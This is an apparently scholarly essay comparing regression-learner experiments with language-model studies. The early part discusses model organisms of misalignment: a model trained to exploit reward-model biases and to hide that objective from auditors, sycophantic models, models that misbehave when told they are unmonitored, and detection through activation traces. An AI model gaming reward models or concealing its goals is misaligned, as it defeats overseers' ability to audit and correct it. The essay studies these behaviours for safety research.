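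One argument against generalizing from regression learners to larger systems is that regression learners lack features that larger systems have. They have no language, so a designer can't tell them what to do. They have no model of the world, so they can't work out whether they are being trained or tested. They take no actions, and they train on a single fixed loss, while companies train language models in several stages with different signals. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* focuses mainly on failures that require a model to understand its situation and reason deceptively, and no regression learner could show these failures, however large it was.

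### Language models as organisms

Misaligned language models fill most of these gaps. Turner and colleagues built models of emergent misalignment that gave coherent answers 99% of the time, up from 67% in earlier work, and produced the effect in models with 0.5 billion parameters instead of 32 billion. Coherence matters in these models for the same reason competence matters in a maze agent. If a model writes gibberish, it has broken down, and its harmful sentences are poor evidence of a misaligned goal.

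*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) uses another language model to rate each answer separately for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The total excludes refusals, code and answers whose ratings couldn't be processed. If 8 of a model's 100 answers are misaligned and 20 are code, its misalignment rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%. This rate depends on the judge and the cutoffs, whereas a regression network's distance from the discrete predictor can be measured without a judge.

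A model from Anthropic comes closer to the regression experiments. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt an earlier model with a hidden objective, using the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on artificial documents about 52 biases of reward models, which are the models that score answers during training. One of these biases favours answers that recommend films. They then used pairs of better and worse answers to train it to exploit all but five of the biases.

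The model exploited those five as well. "Exploit these particular biases" and "do whatever reward models rate highly" both fit the second stage, so the five held-out biases help distinguish between the two rules, as new tasks do in regression. When the researchers trained only on the better answers, the model did not extend the behaviour to the held-out biases. The training method therefore affected which rule the model learned. But the first stage had described all the biases to the model, so the result is far from showing that such an objective would arise without help.

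Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the model to hide its objective. Asking the original model to write the user's side of the conversation revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and asking it to continue a description of an assistant did so in 11.4%. In the replication, both rates fell almost to zero. Someone using these two methods would therefore have reached different conclusions about two models built to the same plan.

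Some model organisms are also trained on very little data. The sycophantic models in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), built to flatter or agree with users, were trained on about 20 examples, repeated ten times for the smaller models. The researchers used five random seeds for models with 7 to 20 billion parameters but only one at 70 billion, because of the cost. By comparison, Gibson and colleagues could train 64 small networks to see how much the seed mattered.

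Training a model on narrow data leaves a trace in its internal activity. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms, including six made by Turner and colleagues. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in internal activity over the first five tokens (words or parts of words). When they added a multiple of this difference to the trained model's activity as it wrote, the model produced text similar to its narrow training data. With this addition, a model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista.

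They then gave these results to an AI agent that had to work out what each organism had been trained on. With five questions to the model, the agent identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent without the results did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions. Broad training, the kind that produces ordinary chat models, left little or no such trace. An interpretability tool could therefore do very well on these organisms by detecting the trace, then fail on a model that became misaligned in ordinary training.

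The likely cause is overfitting. All the narrow examples share a subject, so the model lowers its loss by keeping that subject slightly active all the time. Mixing in unrelated text mostly removed the trace, but sometimes also weakened what the model organism was supposed to learn. Regression networks trained from scratch avoid this problem because they have no earlier version to differ from, but the fine-tuned network that capped its polynomials might have it.

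Researchers who built a set of language models that behaved worse when told nobody was monitoring them later judged their own testbed too toy-like for its results to transfer. Most of the models had 70 billion parameters but still reasoned poorly about their situation. They were usually told outright whether someone was watching. Their behaviour also varied so much between settings that the researchers weren't sure it came from deceptive reasoning. A regression learner is far simpler, so the first two problems would be much worse. The third would be less severe, because an experimenter can compare the learner's predictions with a named rule on as many inputs as necessary.

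### Giving language models regression problems

Researchers can also check the connection directly by putting regression problems into a language model's prompt. Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) found in *From Words to Numbers* that models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 could do linear and nonlinear regression, sometimes better than standard methods such as random forests. These results show that networks not built for regression can do it, but not which rule they follow.

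In *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026) planned a more specific test. They would give linear regression problems to TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, and compare its error with that of one gradient step and of GD++, the variant of gradient descent that von Oswald and colleagues had used. They would then try sine waves. But they report results only for commercial models on a classification task, not for TinyLlama. The commercial models often labelled a new point correctly but were less reliable at recovering the hidden label of an example in the prompt.

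The strongest check against a known optimum is by Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*. They drew functions from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over whole functions. A formula called the kernel, k(x, x′), sets how closely the values at two inputs are related. Some kernels produce smooth curves and others jagged ones. The best prediction at a new input is

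k∗ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

K contains the kernel's values for every pair of examples, k∗ contains its values for each example paired with the new input, and y contains the targets. If the kernel is x·x′, the formula gives the ridge predictor, so the experiment extends the earlier setup to curves.

The researchers gave Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters up to 49 examples. The models' errors generally approached those of Gaussian-process regression and stayed well below those of a rule that copies the target of the nearest example. The two larger models did better than the smallest but did not differ significantly from each other.

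The nearest-example rule is a weak baseline, however. Akata and colleagues give both the variance of the functions and the variance of the noise as 0.001. With these values, always predicting zero has an average absolute error of about 0.036. Copying the nearest example can't do better than that even if the function has the same value there, because the copied value includes its own noise. Predicting the function's exact value would still give an error of 0.025. The range between these two errors is narrow, so similar errors within it are only moderate evidence of similar predictions.

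For some rapidly varying functions, the models had lower errors than the Gaussian-process regression after a few examples. No predictor can beat the true optimum on average, so either this was chance or the Gaussian-process regression was not quite optimal.

Variable names in real data give language models prior information that small regression models lack. In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, prediction problems from 20 scientific datasets. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. With five examples, adding the variable names raised the median R² by 0.343. With 100 examples, it raised the median by only 0.04. Attaching the names to the wrong columns removed nearly all the benefit.

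Without names, the task is close to the artificial one. In this setting, the language models roughly matched conventional methods with five or ten examples, but with 25 or more they did worse than TabPFN, a transformer trained on artificial prediction problems. Language models can therefore learn regression from numbers alone, but not especially well.

Ma, Chen and colleagues also built problems from physical formulas in which the examples didn't determine the answer. In every example the two inputs had the same value, so only their names showed which was which. As a made-up case, suppose the target is kinetic energy, half the mass times the speed squared. The examples (1, 1) → 0.5 and (2, 2) → 4 fit the formula whichever column is the mass. For the new input (2, 3), the answer is 9 if the first column is the mass and 6 if it is the speed.

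In such problems, the models followed the names, and swapping the names reversed the relation they predicted. When the researchers added examples that contradicted the names, the predictions moved gradually towards the examples. In four of the five models, this shift was consistent with Bayesian updating that started from knowledge about the named quantities. A small regression model also needs a starting point to settle such a tie, but it gets one entirely from its training tasks, while a language model can get a different one from each prompt. The markers in the hypothetical polynomial experiment would imitate this effect of the prompt very crudely.

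### Numbers, mechanisms and methods

A number from a regression experiment almost certainly won't carry over to a language model. The threshold number of tasks at which networks switch to ridge regression differs greatly even between the small transformers studied by Raventós and colleagues and those studied by Carroll and colleagues. Trends may carry over better than single values, but the finding that doubling the dimensions roughly doubles the threshold is hard to apply to text, because nobody knows what to count as a dimension.

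Mechanisms are more likely to carry over, but researchers have to look for each one in the larger system. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, looked for gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They point out that earlier studies had trained networks specifically to learn in context, while language models pick up the ability from ordinary text. In LLaMA-7B, in-context learning and gradient descent changed the model's outputs differently and were not equally sensitive to the order of the examples. A single gradient step adds up one term per example, so order doesn't affect it. These results are evidence against a simple equivalence, but a language model might still run some form of gradient descent on a smaller model inside its activations.

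Carroll and colleagues' explanation of the switch between rules might also apply to larger systems, since it is about loss and complexity rather than regression. It predicts that a model can generalize better partway through training than at the end. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* recommends testing copies saved at different points in one training run to see how a failure changes as models become more capable. The same copies could also show whether a language model ever learned the intended rule and then lost it.

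Measurement methods carry over to larger systems most easily, provided researchers recheck them in the new setting. The regression studies measure whether a network is closer to the discrete or the ridge predictor. Akata and colleagues similarly tested which kernel best explained a language model's predictions by calculating how probable each prediction would be under several kernels. The most jagged kernel explained the predictions best and the smoothest explained them worst, even when the data came from smooth functions.

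The researchers then ran the same test on Gaussian-process predictors whose kernels they knew. The test also classified predictions made with the smooth kernel as jagged, because jagged kernels allow a wider range of values and so penalize a miss less. Suppose the smooth kernel's best guess has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the jagged kernel's has a standard deviation of 0.5. A prediction that is 0.3 from the smooth kernel's guess and 0.6 from the jagged kernel's is almost nine times as probable under the jagged kernel, even though it is twice as close to the smooth kernel's guess. After a correction, some of the results favoured smoother kernels, though the models still seemed biased toward functions that vary over short distances.

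Akata and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on smooth functions, and the predictions became much more probable under the smooth kernel. Greater accuracy on smooth functions could produce the same change, so jagged functions are a better test. If a model smoothed out jagged functions too, and its predictions matched the smooth kernel's formula, it would be a language-model counterpart of a network that follows the discrete predictor on new tasks.
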